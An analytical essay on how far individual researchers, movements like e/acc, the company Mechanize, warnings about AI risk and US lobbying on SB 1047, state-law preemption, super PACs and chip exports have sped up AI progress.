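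Both results are weak evidence because they come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, and because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. METR's finding that extra labour from AI has probably sped up Anthropic is also evidence against a value of exactly zero.

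The conversion needs different numbers for money and chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 1% more spending on software research buys 0.35% more labour, and that this labour has a *λ* of 0.4, a figure loosely based on the Stockfish result. Multiplying the two, 1% more money adds about 0.14% to the speed, or two and a half days over five years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, so 1% more research compute adds 0.5%, or nine days. If chips limit research more than engineers do, a group that gets a data centre built sooner may matter more than one that recruits the engineers to use it.

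### Christiano's estimate for safety research

In 2023 Christiano estimated how much harm safety researchers do by making AI more capable as a side effect, relative to the good their safety work does. He multiplied three numbers:

harm ÷ benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*.

*A* is the number of safety researchers divided by the total number of AI researchers. Christiano put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research, and considered both values conservative. *B* is how much safety researchers add to capabilities if they ignore side effects when choosing projects, divided by how much they would add by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%. *C* is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10.

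If *A* and *B* are both 10%, a year of safety research also adds 1% to that year's capabilities progress, which is three or four days' worth. Each of those days does ten times as much harm as a day of safety progress does good, so the side effects cancel about 10% of the year's safety benefit. If *A* is 1% and *B* is still 10%, they cancel about 1%.

*C* is greater than 1 because faster AI leaves less time for everything else people do to prepare for it, such as writing laws. If safety research is one of ten equally important kinds of preparation, losing a month of all ten does ten times as much harm as gaining a month of safety research does good. Christiano thought *C* had been much lower in the past, when little other preparation was happening, and would rise as the world adapted.

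His own final figure was about 1%. He noticed that the calculation counts safety research as only a tenth of what makes AI safer, but counts everything that brings powerful AI closer as capabilities research. More chips, experience with products and newly trained people also bring it closer, and he put research's share at under 30%. Correcting for this lowers the range from 1–10% to 0.3–3%. He also argued that avoiding side effects sacrifices a lot of safety research. He guessed that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, they would lose at least two to four times as much as if they did 30% less of everything, partly because they would crowd into the remaining topics.

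The formula has no term for crowding, but for one additional researcher this matters less than it seems, because crowding reduces what that person adds to both capabilities and safety. If crowding is equally strong in both fields, it cancels out.

Critics mostly dispute *B*. Christiano had the impression that many people in the safety community would put it near 1, and near 10 for the best alignment work. With his other values unchanged, *B* = 1 means that side effects cancel 10% to 100% of the benefit, and *B* = 10 means that they are one to ten times as large as the benefit. Even after his 30% correction, side effects at *B* = 10 are 30% to 300% of the benefit. He accepted that side effects become worth thinking about at *B* = 1 and a major consideration in choosing projects at *B* = 10.

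For *B* to exceed 1, safety researchers would have to help capabilities more by accident than they could on purpose. One critic argued that this is possible because people who worry about advanced AI think harder about what it will look like, and so have ideas others lack. The critic's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano replied that clever ideas have mattered less than the willingness to pay for larger models. He guessed that his own years of work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. Nobody has measured *B*. Since it is an average, a few very influential projects could raise it even if most safety research has no side effects.

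The formula also covers only research. *A* counts people, but a safety-minded person who founds an AI company can bring in far more money and staff than one researcher's share, so the effect of founding companies needs a separate estimate. *C* depends on values as well as facts. An accelerationist who thinks faster AI is good would make *C* negative, and measuring *A* or *B* would not change that.

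### Do small early gains compound?

Conjecture's staff argued that a small gain today can make dangerous AI arrive much earlier. They drew two exponential curves, one starting slightly above the other, and the higher one reached a lethal level of capability years earlier. They later made the same argument with money, saying that a discovery worth $2 billion of investment today, growing by 20% a year, is worth about $12 billion after ten years.

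The simplest model of exponential growth is

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*,

where *C* is now capability and *k* is its growth rate. Suppose a discovery suddenly multiplies capability by *m*. The field then reaches every later milestone earlier by

ln(*m*)/*k*.

The time saved is the same for every milestone because the milestone doesn't appear in this expression. If capability doubles every year, a 10% jump brings every later milestone forward by about 50 days, whether it was one year away or ten. The gap in capability still grows, just as the $2 billion does.

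Shah made this point in reply. He added that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph equalled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe, and that an effect that large would require something like a way to train GPT-3 with GPT-2's compute. Conjecture's staff answered that they meant the graph only to remind people that effects compound, and that nobody understands AI progress well enough for a detailed model to be worth the work.

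As long as speed depends only on current capability, the claim fails even if growth is faster than exponential, which another commenter suggested might make it hold. A field that jumps ahead continues along the same path from a later point, so its lead is always the time it would have needed to get there. Faster-than-exponential growth does make an early gain worth more. If the field needs six months to improve by 10% today and will need one month in five years, a 10% discovery is worth six months today and one month then. Using the slower pace at the time of an early discovery therefore correctly gives a larger estimate of its effect, but that effect doesn't grow afterwards.

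In practice the lead is more likely to shrink. Universities train researchers and companies build data centres on schedules that a new algorithm barely affects. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a lab that starts its research late but can match an earlier starter's path with a smaller share of its compute, because its compute has kept growing in the meantime. Similarly, the field without the discovery catches up partly with resources that arrive anyway. If *λ* is 0.3 and the number of researchers doubles every year with or without the discovery, a two-week lead falls to one week in a little over three years.

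A lead grows only if the discovery changes something besides capability, most likely investment. Cunningham and colleagues include the loop between revenue and compute in their model, and a similar one for data. They also note that much of AI companies' spending depends on investors' expectations. An impressive demonstration could therefore persuade investors to spend money this year that they would otherwise have spent three years later. Even if the demonstration were only two weeks ahead technically, it could bring forward the construction of data centres by much more than two weeks.

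The effect of a lasting increase in the growth rate would also grow over time. If progress becomes 1% faster and stays that way, this saves under four days in the first year and 37 days over ten years. Conjecture's staff say that better results attract attention and investment, which is their better argument. It requires evidence that the money came earlier and stayed, and we can't get that evidence from the exponential curve.

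If AI improved AI research so much that progress sped up without extra people or chips, early gains would be harder to predict. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% and rising, though they call it very uncertain.

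### Checking the shares

People who estimate the effect of a single product or group often forget how many other causes could get similar credit. In 2023 a critic of Christiano's argued that ChatGPT alone had caused roughly $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano objected that OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to fund it, Google's decisions and the success of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) were also important causes. He said that if each got credit on that scale, the total would be many times the real variation in AI investment.

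Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they compared the $10 billion with total AI investment. The critic estimated that total at between $200 billion and $500 billion in 2023, which makes $10 billion 2% to 5% of it. Christiano found that plausible. He guessed that the extra money would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the money was aimed more directly at artificial general intelligence (AGI) than most AI investment. With the value of 0.14 from *GATE*, 2% to 5% more money brings powerful AI forward by 1 to 3 days if it lasts a year and 5 to 13 days if it lasts five, which supports Christiano's estimate. The critic's estimate would require the money to be several times as effective as average AI investment.

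The rule that shares can't exceed the whole works for small changes. If doubling every input doubles research effort, the percentage gains from adding 1% of each input sum to 1%, so estimates of 0.9% for researchers and 0.8% for chips can't both be right. The rule fails when people imagine removing an input entirely. There would be no progress without chips and none without researchers, so each would get credit for all of it. The rule can also fail when some causes slow AI down, because the causes that speed it up can then add up to more than the net change.

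### Putting a date on the replacement

The argument that someone else would have done it is incomplete without an estimate of when. If a rival would have published the same method two months later, the first group brought it forward by two months. If nobody else would have found it for five years, the argument is a weak defence.

The estimated effect of a discovery can depend heavily on when it became useful, as with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture's staff say that a few people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on a language model, knew the trick for years before it spread, and they think this delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano, however, says that the method became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and that AI companies had already discussed it many times,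 so the delay barely slowed progress. Both sides accept that there was a gap between discovery and wide use, but they disagree about when the method would have started to help. Testing it on older models would help settle that.

The date also limits how long an effect lasts. A method that saves a tenth of training compute puts the field about five weeks ahead if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, or three weeks if it grows sixfold. If others would have found the method within six months, most of that lead disappears by then, because the field would have had the method anyway. The rest comes from whatever those other researchers did with the time they saved, which is a gain in research labour that the crowding formula can estimate.

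### Why small contributions add up

Conjecture's staff also objected to Christiano's reasoning because the effects would quickly add up if every safety researcher dismissed their own as small. The arithmetic supports this. In a field of constant size with *λ* = 0.3, one movement that adds 1% to the number of researchers gains five to six days over five years, and ten such movements gain about 53 days.

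Crowding also means that the effects of individual groups add up to less than their combined effect. Suppose the field consists of 100 equal groups, and progress slows by 0.3% if any one of them leaves. Those 100 separate losses add up to 30%, but progress would stop if all the groups left. The other 70% isn't counted in any individual estimate because when one group leaves, the remaining 99 do part of what it would have done.

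An engineer deciding alone whether to take a job should use the individual figure. Someone who proposes a norm or a law should estimate the combined effect of everyone who would follow it. In the same field of constant size, a rule that kept out 1% of researchers would set progress back five or six days over five years, while one that kept out half would slow progress by 19% and set it back more than eleven months.

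## Whether accelerationist movements bring in talent and money

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in May 2022, when four pseudonymous Twitter users announced it in a newsletter. The best known of them, Beff Jezos, has admitted that his announcement was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which develops energy-efficient AI hardware. The movement's name is a mocking reference to effective altruism, whose followers try to do the most good they can and often count AI among the greatest dangers.

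In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders base their philosophy on a physical theory of the origin of life, according to which matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. Living things are good at this, and intelligent ones are better. The founders regard capitalism as another form of intelligence that finds useful resources through competition. They think regulation slows this process by reducing the variety of things people try. They want to speed it up until it reaches a "technocapital singularity", and they don't mind if the minds that get there aren't biological.

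Even if the physics is right, it gives nobody a reason to help. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The founders are less opposed to safety work than their slogans suggest. Verdon and another founder, Bayeslord, have repeatedly said they support alignment work, which Bayeslord calls valuable "reliability engineering".

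Most people who took up the label probably reasoned more simply that technology has generally been good and the danger from AI is small, so faster progress would be better. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, in which he urged people to do everything possible to speed up technology. He and Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their online profiles. The New Atlantis also lists co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom among the people interested in e/acc.

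By 2026 little of the movement was left. *The slow death of the accelerationist* describes it as "for the most part, dead" and explains that once AI had become ordinary, believing in it no longer set anyone apart. A commenter suggested that e/acc faded because its followers got the unregulated technology industry they wanted. Even if so, that doesn't show that the movement caused the lack of regulation.

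### Recruits

One way to test whether e/acc brought researchers into frontier AI is to survey AI companies' staff about why they joined and what they would have done otherwise. Nobody seems to have done this, so the best available evidence is the size of e/acc's audience. Verdon's account had about 67,100 followers when Forbes named him, according to Studio Dirt.

Suppose that one follower in a thousand took a research job at a frontier company because of e/acc, and that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled it. Those 67 people would add about 3.4% to a field of 2,000 researchers. With crowding at *λ* = 0.3, research would go about 1% faster, which gains less than four days in a year. Frontier companies were also hiring so fast that the same 67 people would have made up a much smaller share of the field a year later.

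One in a thousand is a guess, and some safety advocates would call it too high. They consider e/acc's arguments unusually bad and its followers politically weak, and they know of no senior figure at a leading AI company who belongs to it. They also point out that the movement gave its members little to do besides post online. They think e/acc looked bigger than it was because journalists wanted to interview an opponent of AI safety, and Verdon was more colourful than an engineer who had never thought much about the risks.

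Other safety advocates reply that e/acc won over people like Tan, and that ignoring it let its followers persuade people who had never heard the counterarguments. Their first point has merit, because an executive who changes his mind can redirect more people and money than thousands of followers can. The number of followers may therefore be the wrong measure.

### Money

Andreessen and Tan help decide which startups get funding. One could test whether e/acc changed their decisions by comparing their firms' AI investments before and after they adopted the label with those of similar investors who ignored it. Without such a comparison, their use of the label is evidence only of what they believed. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin layer of philosophy over "the industry's same old impulses". If so, investors took up e/acc because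 it justified what they were already doing, and the money would have gone to AI anyway.

The sums involved also make a large effect unlikely. The GATE model implies that 2% more AI investment for a year gains about one day. If total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, gaining that day would have required e/acc to attract $4 billion to $10 billion that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

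Investors respond much more clearly to the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. Maréchal (2026) notes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that this belief was a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors before it went public in June 2026. People who fear AGI can hold this belief as firmly as people who welcome AGI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to pause. An investor who buys shares because AGI seems near may never have heard of e/acc, so crediting the movement with that money would exaggerate its effect.

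### The standing of capabilities work

A movement could also speed up AI by making capabilities research more respectable, so that talented people are more willing to do it. But capabilities research gained most of its respectability before e/acc. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that "people were afraid to talk to me" (Fortune, 2025). Verdon announced e/acc in the same year that OpenAI trained GPT-4.

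The movement may have had more influence on what happened next. The letter Musk signed called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and more than a thousand people signed it at first, including AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Two months later, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The New Atlantis presents e/acc as a reaction to this kind of self-doubt. E/acc may have reassured some engineers who would otherwise have left the field or never entered it.

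Reassuring people who worry about AI can't speed it up by more than their absence would have slowed it down. Some safety advocates argue that AI hardly slows down when these people stay out of it. Anyone who accepts that argument can't consistently say that e/acc sped AI up greatly by persuading worried people to stay.

Yearly surveys of computer science students could test this by showing whether attitudes to frontier work changed after the manifesto. But it would still be hard to separate the manifesto's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had appeared less than a year earlier and gave students more direct reasons to be excited about AI.

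### Whether the dates fit

Progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index sped up in April 2024, almost two years after e/acc began and six months after Andreessen's manifesto. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in October 2024. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning can explain both changes without e/acc, although one could also argue that the movement's recruits and money needed about that long to take effect.

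Later events are even harder to attribute to e/acc. *The slow death of the accelerationist* places the movement's peak in the summer of 2024. METR found a further speed-up after October 2025, when e/acc was already fading, at Anthropic, whose leaders warn about the dangers of AI. None of this rules out a small effect. If e/acc sped up the field by a few days a year, nobody could detect it in an index whose growth rate nearly doubled for other reasons.

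### Mechanize

Mechanize has given accelerationists a more concrete project. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched the company in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as saying they want a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". The founders share e/acc's wish for speed but mostly don't use its name, and there is no sign that Verdon's movement led them to start the company.

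Besiroglu announced that Mechanize would build "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data", according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*. In these environments, a model attempts a task in a simulated workplace, and a program checks the result for use in reinforcement learning. The company started with software engineering. Frontier companies rely heavily on this kind of training, so Mechanize at least supplies something that affects the speed of AI progress.

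How much Mechanize matters depends on who else would have supplied the same training environments, and when. Suppose a frontier company buys environments that its own staff would have finished six weeks later. It can start that part of its training six weeks sooner, and its staff can work on something else in the meantime. Its next model arrives less than six weeks sooner, because the company still needs chips and better algorithms. Estimating this effect would require knowing which companies buy from Mechanize and how much their models improve as a result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’* dismisses Mechanize as a "bottom-shelf startup", but that is an opinion about its quality and doesn't measure its effect.

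The launch angered people who worry about AI. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Mowshowitz was also critical but found the decision easy to explain. In *You Better Mechanize*, he suggests that the founders started the company because they expect AGI to be relatively far off, accept outcomes that he would hate, and expect the problems to be easy and no harder if AI arrives sooner. He thinks these beliefs are wrong, but agrees that anyone who held them would have good reason to start such a company.

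### Whether the course of technology is fixed

The founders of Mechanize also answer the accusation that they are speeding up something dangerous. They think the eventual course of technology is fixed, so they expect somebody to automate all work even if they don't.

Barnett and colleagues cite other independent inventions besides the telephone as evidence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of making aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain a month later. They also cite separate societies that arrived at the same solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs, whose civilisation had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years, he found irrigated farms, cities built on grids, taxes and a professional army.

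They then argue that countries were able to give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job for a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. People have resisted human cloning, but only for about one generation, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, so they expect any country that refuses it to fall behind quickly.

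The same reasoning leads them to reject building AI that only assists people. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. So they expect full automation to win, even if companies start by selling AI assistants.

*No True Scotland* questions the argument's evidence from separate societies. Without a rule for deciding which societies count, a determinist can explain away any society that took a different technological path by saying that it wasn't a true technological civilisation, or that its environment gave it different needs. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument ignores the possibility that humanity will learn to coordinate better. Humanity could then choose its path, even if it has mostly failed to so far.

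*Water Above the Ocean* accepts technological determinism and draws the opposite lesson from it. If governments no longer need their citizens' work, citizens will have to depend on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power citizens still have. Inevitability doesn't make this outcome good, and someone who expects it whatever people do has more reason to be afraid.

If Barnett and colleagues are right, though, their theory also limits what Mechanize can achieve. Without von Ohain, the world would have had a running jet engine one month later. If AI follows this pattern, a company that tries to automate the economy "as fast as possible" can expect to bring automation forward by weeks or months at most, because somebody else is about to do the same.

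Barnett and colleagues could reply that getting automation even a month earlier is worthwhile if it brings cures to billions of people sooner. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the benefits of automation and the dangers of reaching it early, not on whether automation is inevitable. Since they concede that people can delay a technology, they can't use inevitability to avoid asking whether earlier is better. In their short case for speed, they don't mention the risk that advanced AI will escape human control, which is the main reason their critics want more time.

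Their theory is also less certain about timing than the examples suggest. A list of simultaneous inventions leaves out inventions that were possible decades before anyone made them. One determined person might have brought those forward by many years. Estimating how often that happens would require a list of technologies chosen without regard to how many people invented them, with an estimate of when each first became possible.

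### Whether warnings attracted the builders

People who warn about AI are similarly accused of drawing attention to it and so attracting the people who built it. The accusation is usually about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was one of the first people to take the dangers of superhuman AI seriously. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

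The accusation is plausible because a warning that AI could kill everyone is also a claim that AI will be extremely powerful. Some readers will decide to stay away from AI, while others will decide that they had better build it first, or make money from it. Yudkowsky's warnings could have mattered even if only a few readers reacted in the second way, if those few went on to start the leading companies.

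Altman's remark is still weak evidence of a large effect. He can say what influenced him, but he can't easily know what he would have done without that influence. He also has a reason to say that a prominent critic helped bring about his company. Without the introduction, DeepMind's founders might have found another funder within a few months, or they might have given up. The introduction could therefore have sped up AI a great deal or hardly at all, and Alton's account doesn't show which.

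A strict determinist has to say that Yudkowsky's warnings barely sped up AI, since others would soon have started similar companies. Anyone who uses inevitability to excuse Mechanize should excuse Yudkowsky too. If the chips for a model like GPT-4 only became available around 2020, no warning could have brought such a model forward to 2015. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years after the chips became available. Without the people Yudkowsky influenced, that gap might have been four or six years, and nobody knows how to rule that out.

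There is good reason to think an early warning had more effect per person than e/acc did. If Altman is right that researchers were afraid even to discuss AGI in 2014, few people would have replaced a founder who lost interest. By 2023, hundreds of billions of dollars were going into AI, and companies could replace almost anyone. Persuading ten founders in 2010 may therefore have sped up AI more than persuading a thousand engineers in 2023, although the person who persuaded the founders wanted the opposite result.

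Some people concerned about AI risk accept that Yudkowsky helped create DeepMind and OpenAI but don't regret it. They think AGI would otherwise have come from a bank or from a large technology company with less interest in safety. Their defence is about who builds AI, so it could hold even if his warnings made AI arrive sooner.

### Backlash

Vocal accelerationists can also help the people who want AI to slow down. In March 2023 the musician Grimes warned e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out" and causing people at non-profits to panic and "agitate for government regulation". That December the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that moving fast and breaking things was too dangerous with AI, and linked that attitude to e/acc by name.

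Mechanize invites the same reaction. *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, opens with the observation that most technology executives used to have "the decency to lie" about replacing workers. An open promise to automate everyone's job gives supporters of regulation a very useful quotation. Raimondo's speech shows only that a senior official had noticed such statements. Showing that they slowed AI would require evidence that they influenced a law or a large group of voters.

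Warnings about AI provoke a backlash too, and e/acc is partly such a backlash. Its hostility to effective altruism has outlasted most of the e/acc movement. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of President Trump with the message that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Accelerationists and safety advocates may each have recruited for the other side, but nobody has measured which did so more.

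A serious accident would probably change opinion far more than any slogan. Some safety advocates have argued, half in jest, that accelerationists should therefore support reasonable precautions now. They blame the long stagnation of nuclear power on the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and expect an AI disaster to stall AI in a similar way. They added that, by the same logic, people who want a pause should push for speed and wait for the disaster. They meant this second half as a warning against clever schemes, since a catastrophe may leave no one able to benefit from the pause.

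## Whether lobbying against AI rules has made AI faster

A lobbying victory speeds up AI only if the lobbyists changed the decision and the rule they blocked would have slowed research. Accelerationists have won several fights over US policy since 2024, but few of those victories clearly meet both conditions.

How much a rule slows AI research depends on what it restricts. If a company with 2,000 researchers has to move 20 of them to writing safety reports, its research slows by 0.3% with crowding at *λ* = 0.3, so it loses about a day a year. If a permit dispute delays a data centre meant for a tenth of the company's chips by six months, the company has 5% less compute over the year. It then loses about nine days, assuming that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. Both cases are invented, but they show why rules on testing and disclosure usually matter less for speed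 than decisions about power, permits and chips. The exception is a testing rule that lets a regulator forbid a training run, because that can stop the work altogether.

### SB 1047 and Biden's order

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

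Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 comfortably, so its opponents had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. He might have vetoed it even without lobbying, since he objected that the bill judged models by their size and ignored how people use them, and his state depends heavily on AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law from the same state senator, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. If lobbying caused the veto, it delayed a law by about a year and weakened it.

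SB 1047 would probably have had little effect on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the bill's initial threshold, though Epoch calls the figure speculative. The bill would have covered Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, which was trained with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. Fear of lawsuits might have delayed the release of such models, but companies' own researchers can use a model long before the public does.

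President Biden's order of October 2023 used the same threshold. It required developers to notify the government of training runs above it and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had supported his campaign, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal the order. But Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, and he would probably have revoked this one anyway.

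Repealing Biden's AI order can't have saved researchers much time, since a few employees can report test results. It may even have lost them time, because the order also told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas. The government still tests models after the repeal, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a renamed safety institute from the Biden years.

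### Overriding state laws

Accelerationists have put more effort into stopping state AI rules. They argue that a company can't follow dozens of different rulebooks, and they want one national standard that overrides state rules. In 2025 their allies in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

Trump then signed an order in December 2025 to curtail state AI laws. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since that month, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law.

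In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill in Congress's latest attempt to override state AI laws, this time for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The 269-page draft also required federal audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. For these companies, the audits could easily have been more work than the state disclosure laws the bill would have replaced. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

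Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Some newer bills in Congress would go further than state laws by requiring approval before a company releases a model.

The campaign for an override has not yet achieved its main goal. The laws it targets still stand, so their removal can't have sped up AI. The campaign could still have sped up AI by deterring legislators from writing new laws. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the bills that states introduced before and after the December order, particularly in states that stood to lose federal money.

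### Leading the Future

Most of the election money for this campaign came through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The earlier *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

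A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries alone.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The spending against Bores may have frightened other legislators, though they could also have noticed that a candidate with Lasher's views won.

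After that the network became cautious, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among close races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost. Stan puts the AI money behind her at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

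White found that crypto and AI groups together backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve close races to be decided, at a cost of $74.7 million. These combined results look even worse for the industry, but they are easy to misread because more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio race, and the AI groups weren't all on one side. Public First helped unseat a Republican in Colorado, but it spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama candidate who went on to lose.

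*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that pro-acceleration groups struggled to turn money into election victories. Super PACs can still get results from politicians who fear them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress comes from this fear, and that the losses have weakened it. For AI, any effect would mostly come later, since the people elected in November don't take their seats until January 2027.

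### The Action Plan and data centres

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted much of what accelerationists wanted. It supports wider access to compute, exports of complete AI systems to allies, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But it also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, so it aims to speed up AI in some countries and slow it down in others.

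Lobbying's effect on the plan is hard to judge because David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's AI adviser, helped write it and already agreed with much of the industry. Donors and campaigners may have had more influence by helping to put people like him in office than by lobbying officials afterwards.

On the day the White House published the plan, Trump also signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. Such a decision could make research faster. But Biden had signed an order in January 2025 to get AI data centres built on federal land, so some version of the policy would probably have existed under either party. Most data centres also stand on private land and need local approval and a grid connection, and a faster federal review doesn't shorten the wait for equipment such as transformers.

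Local approval for AI data centres became harder to get in 2026. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. According to Parekh, candidates who promised tougher data-centre rules won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. He expects construction to adapt rather than stop. Companies can move a blocked project elsewhere, but they lose time finding another site. If enough communities refuse, they could slow frontier AI more than SB 1047 would have, although many of their voters care mainly about the effects on their own area.

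### Chip exports

Lobbying has succeeded most clearly on chip exports. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 it eased the rules for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running models, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Trump had already said after a summit with Xi Jinping that he would allow the sales, so diplomacy probably mattered too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

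China's government then blocked most of the purchases. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary said that Nvidia had not sold any H200s there, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. But around 600,000 were still in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping. The same month, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

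Huang's lobbying may well have changed American policy, but few chips have reached Chinese companies so far. Even if all 600,000 had, the frontier might not have advanced any faster. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200, and if chip factories are already working at full capacity, each sale to a Chinese company would take a chip away from an American company that is further ahead.

The industry also disliked Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and hadn't replaced it by August 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Since those obligations never applied, the repeal can't have reversed a slowdown, though it may have prevented one.

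Export law can also restrict the companies that accelerationists want to protect. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a 2026 government letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. A lasting order like this could slow research directly if it kept a company's foreign staff from using the models that now do part of their work.

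### What the controls did to Chinese AI

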